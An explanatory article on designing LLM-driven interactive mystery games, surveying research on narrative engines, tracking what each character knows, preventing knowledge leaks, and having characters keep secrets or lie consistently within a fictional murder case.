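Clerc, Lourdeaux and colleagues (2026) measured that conflict in *Creating Hybrid Interactive Narrative Systems with LLM*. They ran three designs on the same world model. Each operation in the model lists the facts that must be true beforehand and the facts it changes. The player is the hunter in a version of *Little Red Riding Hood*. If the hunter kills the wolf too early, the remaining events can't happen and the story gets stuck, as the Hale mystery would if the detective arrested Iris on arrival.

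The open design matches what the player types to an existing operation, and if none fits, the model writes a new one. This gives players a lot of freedom, but the model is then writing the rules that the code enforces. If a detective says he melts the greenhouse lock with acid, and the new operation doesn't check that he has acid, the code will let him melt the lock without any.

The repair design works the same way until no operation is possible, then searches for a series of new events that could lead to the ending. In the third design, each character also acts on its own after the player's turn. A simulated player, GPT-5 mini, played 100 sessions with each design. All scores run from 0 to 1.

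| | Open | With repair | Independent characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player agency | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Author's plan preserved | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Robustness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

Repair raised the share of stories that reached their ending from 52% to 80%, but the player had less say in how they got there. Independent characters left the player free to act but almost completely abandoned the author's plot, so this design wouldn't work for a mystery whose clues have to appear in a sensible order. The agency score counts how many of the player's proposals the system carried out unchanged, so it doesn't show whether those proposals affected the story. Human players might also judge the three designs quite differently.

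## How does each character come to know only what it should?

An engine of this kind holds one version of the facts, but Iris, Tom and Ruth each need a different version. The easiest approach is to send the model all the facts and note which ones the speaker doesn't know, but many models then let the character reveal those facts anyway. The alternative is to keep separate records for each character, which game researchers were doing before language models could write usable dialogue.

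### Beliefs stored in code

*Toward Characters Who Observe, Tell, Misremember, and Lie* (Ryan, Summerville and colleagues, 2015) describes the software behind *Talk of the Town*, a two-player game. The rich founder of a town has died and left everything to a secret lover. One player is the lover, who has to avoid detection for a week. The other is a member of the founder's family, who tries to work out from the town's gossip what the lover looks like. Before play begins, the program simulates seventy years of town life, which leaves about 200 residents who have already met, married and talked about each other. The simulation worked in 2015, but the game was still only a design.

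Each resident has a mental model of every person and place they know about. It consists of separate beliefs about matters such as hair color, employer, and whereabouts on a particular night. In this format, Ruth's belief about the figure near the greenhouse might look like this:

| Field | Ruth's belief |
|---|---|
| Subject | The figure in the green coat |
| Value | Tom |
| Evidence | Her own observation, from the garden, at nine |
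| Strength | High, but fading with time |
| Belief it replaced | None |
| Accurate? | No |

Ruth can't read the last row, which lets the program keep track of her mistake without correcting it.

The system has nine kinds of evidence. Residents form beliefs by observing others, by noticing things about themselves, and by hearing lies. They may also confuse two similar people, which could explain Ruth's mistake if the coat reminded her of Tom's, or invent a detail without meaning to. Beliefs spread when residents repeat them or eavesdrop. Over time, a resident may forget a belief, or it may mutate, with brown hair more likely to be remembered as black than as white. Striking details last longer, so residents remember hair better than chins.

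Each piece of evidence has a strength, which depends on its type and fades with time. If the evidence came from another resident, its strength also depends on how much the listener likes the speaker and how firmly the speaker believes it. The strength of a belief is the sum of the strengths of its evidence. When new evidence contradicts a belief, the program adds up the support for the rival belief separately, and the resident switches once the rival is stronger. In one example, Jack has often seen Jill with long hair, and a good friend confirmed it yesterday, so he doesn't believe a near-stranger who says it is short. Then his wife also says it is short. The two recent statements outweigh his older evidence, and he changes his mind.

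A resident who hears a lie treats it as an honest statement, but the program marks it as a lie and can later trace where a rumor started. In the 2015 version, the liar kept no record of the lie, so Iris would have had nothing to help her keep her alibi consistent.

Tarn Adams created *Dwarf Fortress*, a simulation game in which characters spread rumors. He told Ryan and colleagues that he was wary of giving characters unreliable memories because players might take the mistakes for bugs. A detective could likewise take Ruth's mistake for a bug, so the author needs a clue, such as the tailor's label, to show that it is part of the story.

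### Memories stored as sentences

A system like this can represent only the kinds of belief its programmers defined, and someone still has to turn the data into dialogue. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) instead stored memories as ordinary sentences for 25 characters, played by GPT-3.5, in a village called Smallville. The game server sends each character information only about the people and objects within a set distance. The software saves each observation, with the time, in that character's memory stream, a list of everything the character has experienced.

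The list soon becomes too long to send to the model, so the software scores every memory each time the character has to act:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Recency falls by 0.5% for every game hour since the software last retrieved the memory, so it halves in just under six game days. The model rates each new memory's importance from 1 to 10. Tidying a room got a 2, and asking somebody on a date got an 8. Relevance is how close the memory is in meaning to the current situation. The software measures it by converting both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and comparing the lists. It then rescales each of the three measures so that the lowest-scoring memory gets 0 and the highest gets 1, and adds them up. The model receives as many of the top memories as will fit in its prompt.

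Suppose Ruth has three memories, and at ten the next morning the detective asks her who was near the greenhouse.

| Memory | Hours since last retrieved | Importance | Relevance before rescaling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A figure in a green coat was near the greenhouse | 13 | 9 | 0.8 | 0.90 + 1.00 + 1.00 = 2.90 |
| She watered the roses | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 + 0.00 + 0.40 = 1.40 |
| Mr Hale promised her a raise | 168 | 6 | 0.3 | 0.00 + 0.57 + 0.00 = 0.57 |

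If there is room for only one memory, the model receives the one about the figure in the coat. It can't receive Tom's theft, because Ruth never saw it and it isn't in her stream. The score determines which memories she recalls at a given moment, but what she can know depends on what the software put in the stream.

Characters also draw conclusions, a process that Park and colleagues call reflection. When the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the model reads the 100 latest memories and suggests three questions about them. The software retrieves memories relevant to each question, and the model writes conclusions that cite the memories supporting them. These conclusions are also added to the stream. Without reflection, a student named Klaus chose to spend an hour with the neighbor he ran into most often, although they barely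 knew each other. With reflection, he chose Maria, who shares his interest in research. Ruth might wrongly conclude that Tom killed Mr Hale and cite the coat as evidence, but an author could use that citation to see how she reached her conclusion.

Planning keeps a character's day coherent. The model outlines the day in five to eight parts, then divides them into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, a character named Klaus would eat lunch at noon, then again at 12:30 and 1:00.

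### How news spread in Smallville

At the start of a two-day simulation, only Sam knew that he was running for mayor, and only Isabella knew that she was planning a Valentine's Day party. By the end, eight of the 25 characters knew about Sam and 13 knew about the party. In the characters' memory streams, the researchers found the conversation in which each of the others had heard the news, so no character knew it without being told. Five of the 12 characters Isabella invited came to the party. Three others had something else to do, and four said they were interested but hadn't planned to go.

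To test the parts of the design, Park and colleagues had 100 people rank answers to interview questions by believability, then used a statistical method to turn the rankings into ratings.

| Who answered | Rating |
|---|---|
| Full system | 29.9 |
| Without reflection | 26.9 |
| Without reflection or planning | 25.6 |
| People hired online to answer in character | 23.0 |
| Without any of the memory stream | 21.2 |

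The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The hired people had watched a replay of the character's life, but they weren't professional writers, so the result doesn't mean the system outperformed a good author. Because the rankings measured believability, a highly ranked answer could still be wrong.

Some answers were wrong. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy but said he hadn't been following the election closely. Tom Moreno, a shopkeeper, remembered what he meant to discuss at the party but wasn't sure there was a party, because the software had retrieved one memory without the other. Isabella knew Sam was running but added that he would make an announcement the next day, which nobody had told her. Yuriko described her neighbor Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Characters rarely invented whole experiences, but in a mystery, even a small embellishment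 like Isabella's could send the detective after a false lead.

Later game research has rarely copied the full design. Of the 42 papers that Mian and colleagues reviewed, 31% give characters long-term memory and 38% use some form of reflection. Cost may be one reason, since simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars. Models have become much cheaper since 2023, though.

### Filtering events for Ruth

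A simpler method is enough for a mystery with three suspects. Bicking keeps a single log of events in Intra and filters it before each character speaks, using three rules. A character receives only events that happened in the room it was in at the time. The game can also hide particular events, such as a private conversation between two other characters. A character's thoughts are visible only to that character.

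If the game applied the first rule strictly, Ruth would be useless as a witness. She was outside, so filtering events by room would remove everything that happened in the greenhouse, including the figure in the coat. The game needs to be able to send her part of an event.

| What happened at nine | Iris receives | Tom receives | Ruth receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris, in her green coat, killed Mr Hale in the greenhouse | The whole event | Nothing | A figure in a green coat was near the greenhouse |
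| Tom stole wine from the cellar | Nothing | The whole event | Nothing |

This still doesn't give Ruth her false belief that the coat is Tom's. That belief comes from a mistaken inference, not from any event in the log, so the author has to write it into her notes as something she is sure of. Filtering can produce some other false beliefs by itself. In Smallville, each character has a private map of the village and updates a place only on returning to it. With a map like that, Ruth would still say the coat was on its hook if Iris moved it after Ruth had left the hall.

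The rest of the game then has to preserve that belief. If it uses shared notes like the story cards in *AI Dungeon*, the detective's first question about the coat could trigger the card that identifies Iris as the coat's owner, and the model playing Ruth would receive the solution. Any checker also has to compare Ruth's replies with her own record, not with the world state.

If the detective later shows Ruth the tailor's label, the game adds that event to her record, which now contains evidence for both owners. The model may or may not have her change her mind. If the author needs her to change it, code can replace the old belief when she sees the label, or add up the evidence on each side as *Talk of the Town* does.

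### Telling the model what a character doesn't know

This bookkeeping would be unnecessary if a model could read the whole story and leave out what Ruth doesn't know. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether models can do this. In one scene, a character who speaks no Spanish overhears two mechanics say in Spanish that a mirror is in the warehouse. A companion asks the character what the mechanics said. The model's input includes the Spanish sentence and a list of the languages the character knows.

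A model might guess the warehouse by luck, so each scene has a twin with a different object and place. The measure is

net use = share of replies that name the scene's own fact − share that name the twin's fact

A model that guesses without using the hidden fact scores about zero on average. In the main test, 11 small and medium-sized models with downloadable weights averaged 67 percentage points for speech in an unknown language and 72 for speech out of earshot. When asked about a conversation the game had marked as inaudible, one character answered "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

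When asked separately whether the character could understand the speech, 10 of the 11 models were right in at least 87% of scenes, but they leaked just as often in the scenes they had judged correctly. Hidden facts also affected what characters did. When four of the models chose which of two places a character would search, changing the hidden fact moved their choices by 49 to 63 points.

Commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 1 point, Claude Opus 5.5 reached at most 5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro at most 9. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points when it had only the list of languages, but 3 points when it reasoned for longer. Paying for one of the better models may not let a studio skip the filter, because some of the good results depended on the prompt's format. Gemma 4 31B, an open model, went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout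 of the scene's data. Four changes together raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points and Sonnet from 0.5 to 13. A designer who rearranges a prompt therefore needs to test for leaks again, even if the facts in it stay the same.

A rule that the character knows only what it could perceive and understand lowered the open models' net use of the secret by about 20 points, from above 80. A better prompt had the model first list what the character could perceive, then answer from that list. This cut leaks by 65% on average, but some models put the secret in the list.

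Filtering in code stopped the leaks completely. In a second set of scenes, which also included hidden actions and private messages, the open models' net use averaged 61 points with the full scene. It fell to zero when the software replaced each hidden event with what the character could still observe, such as somebody putting something away, and the characters kept using the facts they were allowed to know. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks, but characters then reported the observable part in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% when the software kept it.

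These scenes were short, with one secret each, and the software had a correct record of who had perceived what. A long game has to build that record during play. If it wrongly records that Ruth was in the cellar, the filter will give her Tom's secret.

### What the model learned in training

A filter can withhold only information the game would otherwise send to the model, not what the model learned in training. In Smallville, a character's name, Adam Smith, was enough for GPT-3.5 to bring up *Wealth of Nations*, which nobody there had mentioned. The problem is much worse when a game uses characters from a famous book, because the model may know the whole plot.

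*TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 14 characters from *Harry Potter*, *The Lord of the Rings*, *Twilight* and *The Hunger Games*. It placed each character at a moment in its story, such as Christmas of Hermione's first year at school, and asked about events before and after it. First-year Harry shouldn't be able to name his future wife. Ron was there when Harry received the Invisibility Cloak but Hermione wasn't, so she shouldn't claim to have seen it. The prompt gave the date and instructed the model not to mention anything later.

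The researchers tried two remedies. In the first, the software searched the books for useful passages, but only up to the chosen moment. In the second, the model made two separate checks before answering. One identified which book and chapter the question was about and whether that was in the character's future, and the other determined whether the character had been present. The software added the results to the prompt as warnings. The table shows the share of GPT-4o's answers that GPT-4 Turbo judged to fit what the character should know.

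| Method | Future events | Events the character missed | Events the character attended | Other facts about the past |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 46% | 74% | 90% | 65.5% |
| Search of earlier passages | 51% | 74% | 92% | 74.5% |
| Separate checks | 94.5% | 84% | 83% | 68.5% |
| Both | 95.5% | 89% | 86% | 79.5% |

Limiting the search to earlier passages barely improved answers about the character's future, because the model could describe the ending without a retrieved passage. The checks helped far more, but they depend on the model recalling the book well enough to place the question in the story. With them, Mistral 7B, a much smaller model, improved only from 44.5% to 55%. The checks also made GPT-4o somewhat more likely to deny things the character had experienced.

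Knowledge from training may not explain all the failures. Half of the questions about the future described the event, for instance by asking first-year Harry how he felt when he and Ron took the enchanted car to school. A model could fail that question without having read the books, just by going along with the interviewer. A model playing a suspect could go along with a player's bluff in the same way.

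In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) tried to use training to remove knowledge a character shouldn't have. For each of nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Voldemort, they trained a separate copy of a small model, LLaMA 7B, on about 1,600 invented scenes from that character's life. A few were "protective" scenes, in which somebody keeps asking about things the character couldn't know. For example, an ancient Roman asked to write Python code should be baffled. Shao and colleagues found that a small number of these scenes also taught the model to act ignorant about topics the scenes hadn't covered.

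A model playing an ancient Roman can fairly easily act ignorant of Python, because the character never has a reason to discuss it. Ahn and colleagues point out that questions about the character's own story are harder, and that their test would have needed a separately trained character for each of 219 moments. Training also doesn't suit Ruth well, because her knowledge should change as soon as she sees the tailor's label.

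More recent tests also show that models can recognize the limits of a character's knowledge without respecting them. *CHARM* (2026) first asks whether a character knows about something from another era or fictional world, then asks an ordinary question about it without mentioning the limit. Zhang reports that models recognize the limit in the first question but still answer the second.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Staying In Character*, combined filtering with an explicit option to say "I don't know". Their system, ReverieMem, goes through a novel and tags each fact with the characters who could know it. A character qualifies by taking part in an event, by observing it, by belonging to an organization in which it is public, or because everyone in that world knows it. If *F* is the set of all facts and *V*(*f*) is the set of characters tagged on fact *f*, then character *c* can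 retrieve only

*F*c = { *f* in *F* : *c* is in *V*(*f*) }

They tested the system on eight novels, including *Dracula* and *Treasure Island*, with 4,386 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and an option to decline. The combined score is a weighted harmonic mean, so a character that declines every question scores zero.

| System, all using GPT-5 mini | Answered correctly when the character could know | Declined when it couldn't | Combined score |
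|---|---|---|---|
| Character profile only | 36.4% | 38.2% | 37.2 |
| Ordinary search of the book | 63.8% | 10.0% | 18.9 |
| ReverieMem | 68.1% | 81.2% | 73.3 |
| ReverieMem, ignoring the tags | 55.0% | 49.8% | 52.6 |
| ReverieMem, with random tags | 30.5% | 77.2% | 41.6 |

Ordinary search made characters better informed but much worse at declining questions they shouldn't be able to answer, because it gave them passages from scenes they had missed. The tags raised correct refusals from about 50% to 81%. This comparison favors ReverieMem, though, because the competing systems had no such tags, and the researchers' judgments about who could know what determined both the tags and the correct answers. The advantage is realistic for a game, whose author knows who saw what, but the test provides little evidence about whether software could work this out by itself.

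Even with correct tags, characters answered 19% of the questions they should have declined. They might have drawn on the model's memory of the novel or guessed one of the options. Tang and colleagues leave detective plots with deliberately unequal information to future work.

The Hale mystery isn't in any model's training data, but its author should still choose unfamiliar names and avoid a plot that closely follows a famous one. If the story takes place in 1930, the author also has to watch for general knowledge from after that date, which could lead Ruth to suggest a DNA test.

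### One writer or several

Keeping each character's information separate requires a separate model call for each character, and the resulting conversation may be worse. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways to generate a conversation between two characters with private goals, such as selling a chair for $100 and buying it for $80. In the first, one model knew both goals and wrote the whole conversation. In the second, each character had its own call and knew only its own goal and secrets. The third also used separate calls, but each character could read the other's private information.

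The researchers generated 450 conversations for each version with GPT-3.5 and again with Mixtral, an open model. GPT-4 then rated how well the characters achieved their goals. Separate characters with private information did worst overall. When two characters had to find a friend they had in common, those who shared information did almost as well as the single writer. A larger gap remained when they were bargaining, so the lack of information can't have been the only problem. The single writer always brought the two sides to a deal, while separate characters tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely.

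Human raters also found the single writer's conversations more natural. Characters played separately were wordy and repeated themselves, and asking them to be brief didn't easily fix this. Training GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations by a single writer helped only a little. These models are old, and newer ones may write better dialogue when they play one character at a time.

A mystery shouldn't aim for the single writer's high scores, because a suspect who quickly reaches an understanding with everyone makes a weak obstacle. The single writer can also leak hidden facts. Zhang found that the open models used such facts only 6 points less often when they wrote a character's line as the author of the scene rather than as the character. A model that knows the solution might therefore have Ruth hint at it when she talks to Iris. The game could use separate calls for any conversation about the murder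 and let a single model write the household's small talk, as long as that model never receives the solution.

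## Can a character keep a secret it has been told?

Filtering keeps Tom's theft out of Ruth's context, but Tom is supposed to know about it. If the model that plays him has never read that he was stealing wine at nine, it can't make him nervous about the cellar. The obvious solution is to put the theft in his context and instruct the model not to reveal it, but Tom may still give the secret away, as some models did in the Hangman experiments even with private notes, or become so evasive that the detective gets nowhere.

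### Why a secret in the context affects the reply

Anything in the context can affect what the model writes next, and an instruction such as "don't mention the wine" doesn't lock the secret away. For Tom's replies to reveal nothing at all, every possible reply would need the same probability whatever he was hiding:

P( reply | conversation, Tom stole wine ) = P( reply | conversation, Tom has nothing to hide )

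A model that met this condition would gain nothing from knowing the secret, because Tom would behave exactly as an innocent cook does.

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, measured how far models fall short of keeping a secret. They gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one written with a given word. Guessing would be right half the time. In a second version, they told the model writing the story to avoid every theme and image connected with the word.

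| Model | Right story picked: told not to reveal the word | Right story picked: told to avoid anything connected with it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79% | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 64% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 21% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42% | 9% |

No story contained its secret word. But when the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens, and the guesser named the word on its first try.

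The low figures in the last column are leaks too. Told to avoid its secret word, "patience", Opus wrote about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at over ninety miles an hour. The guesser kept choosing the wrong story because the right one looked so unlike its word, but a reader who knew about the instruction could reverse the choice. Under the same instruction, Sonnet used a lighthouse as the setting for about two-thirds of its stories, but not for the one whose secret word was "lighthouse". A cook who talks freely about every room in the house except the cellar would give himself away in the same way.

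The strict instruction made it much harder to name the word outright. Guessers with 20 tries named it in 45 of 210 stories under the ordinary instruction and in two under the strict one. That helps less in a mystery, where the detective only has to choose among three suspects.

Holtzman and West suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text as it writes. To avoid a word, the model has to attend to it, and the word can then sway the story's many choices between almost equally good options. They didn't look inside the models to check, but their decoy experiment fits the idea. When the prompt told Llama 4 to focus on a second word instead, guessers did no better than chance on the real secret but picked out the decoy 71% of the time. An author could try the same with Tom by giving him something harmless to be embarrassed about, such as a burnt sauce.

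Stories probably exaggerate the problem for games, because the model writing them could choose any subject. A one-sentence answer about nine o'clock leaves less room for stray imagery than six paragraphs of fiction. Short jokes leaked nothing, mainly because models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. A more capable model may not help. In the Llama 3 family, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter models showed no leakage, while the 70-billion-parameter model's stories gave away the secret 84% of the time.

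### When evasiveness gives the secret away

Refusing to answer can also reveal that a character has a secret. Suppose the detective thinks there is a 50% chance that Tom is hiding something. If Tom dodges a question 80% of the time when he has a secret and 20% of the time when he doesn't, one dodge raises the detective's estimate to 80%. A second dodge, on a separate question, raises it to 94%. The author could make innocent characters dodge just as often, so that dodging wouldn't be evidence of a secret, but the player would then learn less from every conversation.

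In a mystery, it is usually fine for the player to notice that a character has a secret. Evasion becomes a problem when it leads nowhere or looks like a malfunction. GameLuster's *Uncover the Smoking Gun Review* describes questioning a security robot about a murder committed between ten and eleven. The robot said it had been updating from 10:20 to 10:50, then said it was rebooting when somebody wiped the cameras at 11:20. When challenged, it apologized for the mix-up and explained that the reboot was part of the update. The reviewer often couldn't tell whether a suspect was hiding something or had misunderstood the question, and thought it took far too long to get a simple fact out of the robot.

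### The Chameleon

The board game The Chameleon turns this trade-off into a contest. Everyone sees a list of 16 words, such as foods, and everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows which word is the secret one. Players take turns giving a one-word hint, then vote on who the chameleon is. If they accuse the wrong person, the chameleon wins. If they accuse the chameleon, it gets one guess at the secret word and wins if it is right. A hint therefore has to show the other players that whoever gave it knows the word, without revealing the word to the chameleon.

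In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2026) had language models play about a hundred four-player games for each row below, with GPT-5 always as the chameleon.

| Model playing the other three | Caught the chameleon | Caught chameleon guessed the word | Won the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 93% | 3% |
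| GPT-4o | 43% | 98% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% | 83% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29% | 82% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 23% | 91% | 2% |

A random accusation would be right 25% of the time, so the four stronger models were clearly using the hints to find the chameleon. But their hints also told it the word. The players would have done far better by ignoring the secret, giving meaningless hints and all voting for whoever went first. That catches the chameleon in one game out of four, and it then has to guess blindly among 16 words:

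1/4 × 15/16 = 23%

These are models from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may play better.

The 2025 technical report of the same name by Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu works out how well the players could do if they agreed on a strategy beforehand. Let *N* be the number of players and *K* the number of words. If the hints hardly depend on the secret, nobody can spot the chameleon, and

P( players win ) ≤ 1/*N* + ((*N* − 1)/*N*) × √( (*K* − 1)*α* / *K* )

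Here *α* is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the hints for any two words, a standard measure of how easily samples can be told apart. It is zero when the hints are the same for every word. With four players and 16 words, the limit is 25% at *α* = 0 and 32% at *α* = 0.01. (The published formula mistakenly divides the second term by *N* once more because the proof drops a factor of *N*.) If each word instead has its own distinctive hints, the chameleon can work out the secret, and the players' chance of winning shrinks exponentially as more of them give hints, though more slowly than in the published formula for this case.

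A better strategy lies in between. With 15 words and four players, each hint names the words still in play and strikes out three, always keeping the secret. The chameleon has to strike out three as well, without knowing which word to keep. If it goes first, it removes the secret by mistake one time in five, and if it goes last, one time in two. The others then know who it is. But the chameleon also knows that the secret is one of the three words it removed, so it guesses correctly a third of the time. In general, if each hint strikes out *m* words,

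P( players win ) ≥ ( (ln(*N* + 1) + 0.4) / *N* ) × ( (*m* − 1)/*m* )

which comes to 33% here, against 23% for saying nothing useful. The language models had no chance to agree on such a code, so it is fairer to compare them with the 23%.

### How much each hint reveals

In one game with Llama 3.1 70B, the secret word was "pizza", and the hints were "cheese", "Italy" and "oven". If the foods that fit a hint are all equally likely, the information it reveals, in bits, is

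log₂( candidates before / candidates after )

Sixteen foods make four bits in all. By a rough count, the hints reveal three of them.

| Hint | Foods that still fit | Information revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | Pizza, taco, lasagna, burger, sandwich, pasta | 1.4 bits |
| Italy | Pizza, lasagna, pasta | 1.0 bit |
| Oven | Pizza, lasagna | 0.6 bits |

This count understates the leak, because "cheese" comes to mind much more readily for pizza than for a taco. GPT-4.1, playing the chameleon against copies of itself, guessed the secret about 85% of the time from the first hint alone and about 95% of the time from all three. Later players gave away less, and the chameleon's accuracy dropped sharply when it saw one of their hints instead of the first player's.

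Karabag and colleagues told the Llama players who knew the secret word to be as cryptic as possible, but this raised their win rate only from 6% to 7%. A caught chameleon, also Llama, guessed the word 68% of the time, down from 86%. But the players caught the chameleon in only 22% of games, down from 44%, because their cryptic hints looked like a chameleon's bluffs.

Steering did somewhat better. The researchers compared the model's internal activations under instructions to be revealing and under instructions to be cryptic, then added the difference to the activations while the model chose its hint. The hints for "pizza" became "herb", "mushroom" and "yeast". The caught chameleon's success rate fell to 48%, though this figure is rough because the chameleon was caught only about 20 times with steering. The players won 11% of games, still less than half of what they would have won by ignoring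 the word. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial models don't offer.

### Four ways to protect Tom's secret

| Remedy | What it guarantees | What scene it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to keep the secret | Nothing | None |
| Review each draft and rewrite it | Nothing, though it should catch blatant leaks | A deliberate slip of the tongue, unless the reviewer has permission to let it through |
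| Give the secret only to a separate model, never to the one that speaks | The wording of a reply can't depend on the secret | Tom goes pale when the detective mentions claret |
| Have the engine release the secret on a condition | The same as above, until the condition is met | The detective wins a confession by a route the author didn't foresee |

Thomas (2025), in *Building an Interactive Detective Game with Multi-Agent AI*, relies on a prompt alone. The game has five suspects. The prompt for the victim's sister gives her an alibi, a $2 million insurance policy as her motive, and an instruction to answer in character, but it doesn't specify which of these facts she should hide. One possible improvement Thomas lists is keeping a record of what each suspect has revealed. The current prompt-only design needs just one model call per reply, and an occasional early confession may not matter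 in a short comic mystery.

In *AI Alibis*, an open-source murder mystery, the player questions suspects about the death of Victim Vince. The story and alibis are fixed, and each suspect is hiding something and knows useful things about the others. Players learn from the opening screen that the secrets are in the suspects' contexts, and that a process of critique and revision discourages the suspects from revealing them.

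If the Hale mystery worked like this, a question to Tom about nine o'clock might go through three passes:

1. Draft: the model playing Tom has read about the theft. It writes, "In the cellar, sir, seeing to the claret."
2. Critique: a second call compares the draft with Tom's rules. It objects that he has placed himself in the cellar and mentioned wine before the detective has found the gap in the rack.
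3. Revision: a third call rewrites the line to meet the objection. The detective reads only "Downstairs, same as every evening."

The reviewer doesn't have to stay in character or please the player, so it may well notice leaks that the first model missed. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often it does. If 5% of Tom's drafts contained a leak and the reviewer missed one leak in ten, he would have a 39% chance of leaking at least once in 100 replies. A stricter reviewer would miss fewer leaks but would also object to "downstairs", so Tom would again answer "I couldn't say, sir."

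A reviewer that reads one reply at a time can also miss a leak spread over several. The word "downstairs" is harmless, and so is a later remark that it was cold down there, but after a complaint about dust on the bottles, the detective can work out that Tom was in the cellar. To catch this, the reviewer would have to read the whole conversation and judge what the detective can now conclude, which is much harder than spotting the word "wine".

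The third remedy removes the secret from the speaking model's context. Google's *Neural Noir* describes a mystery game in which one model writes the whole plot and each character receives only its own information, so players can't get the solution by talking to the story generator. This kind of filtering eliminated leaks in Zhang's tests. It suits Ruth, but not Tom and Iris, because they are hiding things they did themselves.

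The author could give Tom's model a thinner version, such as "You were downstairs at nine and would rather not discuss it." The detective can then learn nothing from Tom's wording beyond what that sentence contains, except by a lucky guess, however hard he presses. But the model may invent an alibi and have Tom say that he was polishing silver in the pantry, which the game then has to record as something Tom claimed. And if the detective bluffs about missing claret, Tom will be puzzled, when a guilty man would be nervous.

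### Releasing the secret when the player has earned it

Tom has to confess eventually, so the engine can withhold the secret at first and add it to his context later. Rahmati and Zhao built their interrogation game this way. It stores the case as a tree of facts and claims, and each one becomes available only after the player has uncovered the one above it. With Tom, the player might first uncover "he was downstairs", then "he was in the cellar", and then "he was stealing wine".

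Three models handle each question. The first picks the most relevant available fact, or none. The second receives that fact with the player's question and writes the suspect's reply. The third checks whether the reply conveyed the fact. If it did, the game marks the fact as revealed and makes the facts below it in the tree available. The first model receives more of the tree, but the player never reads its output. To reach the next stage, the player must select two of the suspect's statements that contradict each other. The suspect then gives in, using lines a writer composed in advance, and he confesses after four stages.

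This lock prevented the early confessions that ten of the 33 players got without it, but nobody got a confession legitimately either. In the 20-minute sessions, no player found more than three contradictions, and nine found none, so the test doesn't show that players can reach the ending. The two versions also used different stories, and only the locked one displayed the facts on a board, so it isn't clear how much each part of the design contributed to other differences between them.

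Most complaints about the locked version were about the suspect revealing facts unprompted. Its second model had to keep him defensive while including the chosen fact in that reply, so he blurted it out even when the first model had picked one only loosely related to the question. Given a fact about an escape through tunnels, for example, he might act as though the detective had just mentioned tunnels. Players didn't clearly prefer either version. None of the nine survey questions showed a statistically significant difference, including the one about whether the suspect gave up the truth too easily.

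Rahmati and Zhao suggest letting the suspect withhold an unlocked fact until the player naturally insists on it. For Tom, the engine could add the theft to his context once the detective has found the gap in the wine rack, and allow him to confess without requiring it. Tom could then evade a few questions before confessing, and a leak at that stage would do no harm. The author still has to choose the unlocking condition well. If only the wine rack counts, a detective who works out the theft from the wine dealer's account will accuse Tom correctly, but Tom will respond as if he knows nothing about it. The engine should accept any evidence that proves the theft, but not an accusation alone, because players could then unlock the confession by guessing.

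## Can a character lie on purpose, and can the player tell?

A game can protect Tom's secret by keeping the theft out of his context, because he has to say very little. Iris, however, has to answer questions about the murder all evening, and many of her answers must be false. Her story should also fail at the right moment, because the detective has nothing to find if the murderer's alibi always holds. The game therefore has to track her lies as carefully as the facts.

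### What Iris needs in order to lie

A lasting lie requires four things: the truth, a cover story, a record of what the liar has told each person, and a rule for when evidence breaks the story. If any is missing, Iris will eventually contradict something in a way the author didn't plan.

| What is missing | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The truth | The detective asks who else could have worn her green coat. Iris, who knows only her alibi, sees no danger and says nobody could, because she keeps it locked up. She has now put herself at the greenhouse while still claiming to have been in her office. |
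| The cover story | Iris knows that she needs an alibi and makes one up. She was walking the dog, she says, but the house has no dog. |
| The record | Iris tells the detective that she was in her office until ten. At breakfast she tells Tom that she went to bed at half past eight with a headache, and Tom repeats this to the detective. |
| The breaking rule | The detective shows Iris the tailor's label with her name in it, and she goes on insisting that she has never seen the coat. In another game, he only pretends to have a witness, and she confesses. |

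An ordinary consistency check can't supervise her, because it compares each sentence with the world state and would object to the alibi every time. Her lies have to fit what her listener knows instead. If *C* is everything she has told a listener and *E* is the evidence that listener has seen, her story holds as long as

*C* ∪ *E* contains no contradiction

The office alibi is false, but a detective who has seen only the body has no reason to reject it. When Tom repeats the headache story, the detective learns of another claim by Iris, which puts her somewhere else at the same time. The game needs to keep a separate *C* and *E* for each listener and update them when characters talk to each other.

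*Exploring Large Language Models for Communication Games* (2023) similarly separates lies from errors in Werewolf, a party game in which hidden werewolves pose as villagers. It treats a player as hallucinating if the player contradicts itself within a single reply, but not if a werewolf denies being one or a player invents an accusation, because good human players tell both kinds of lie.

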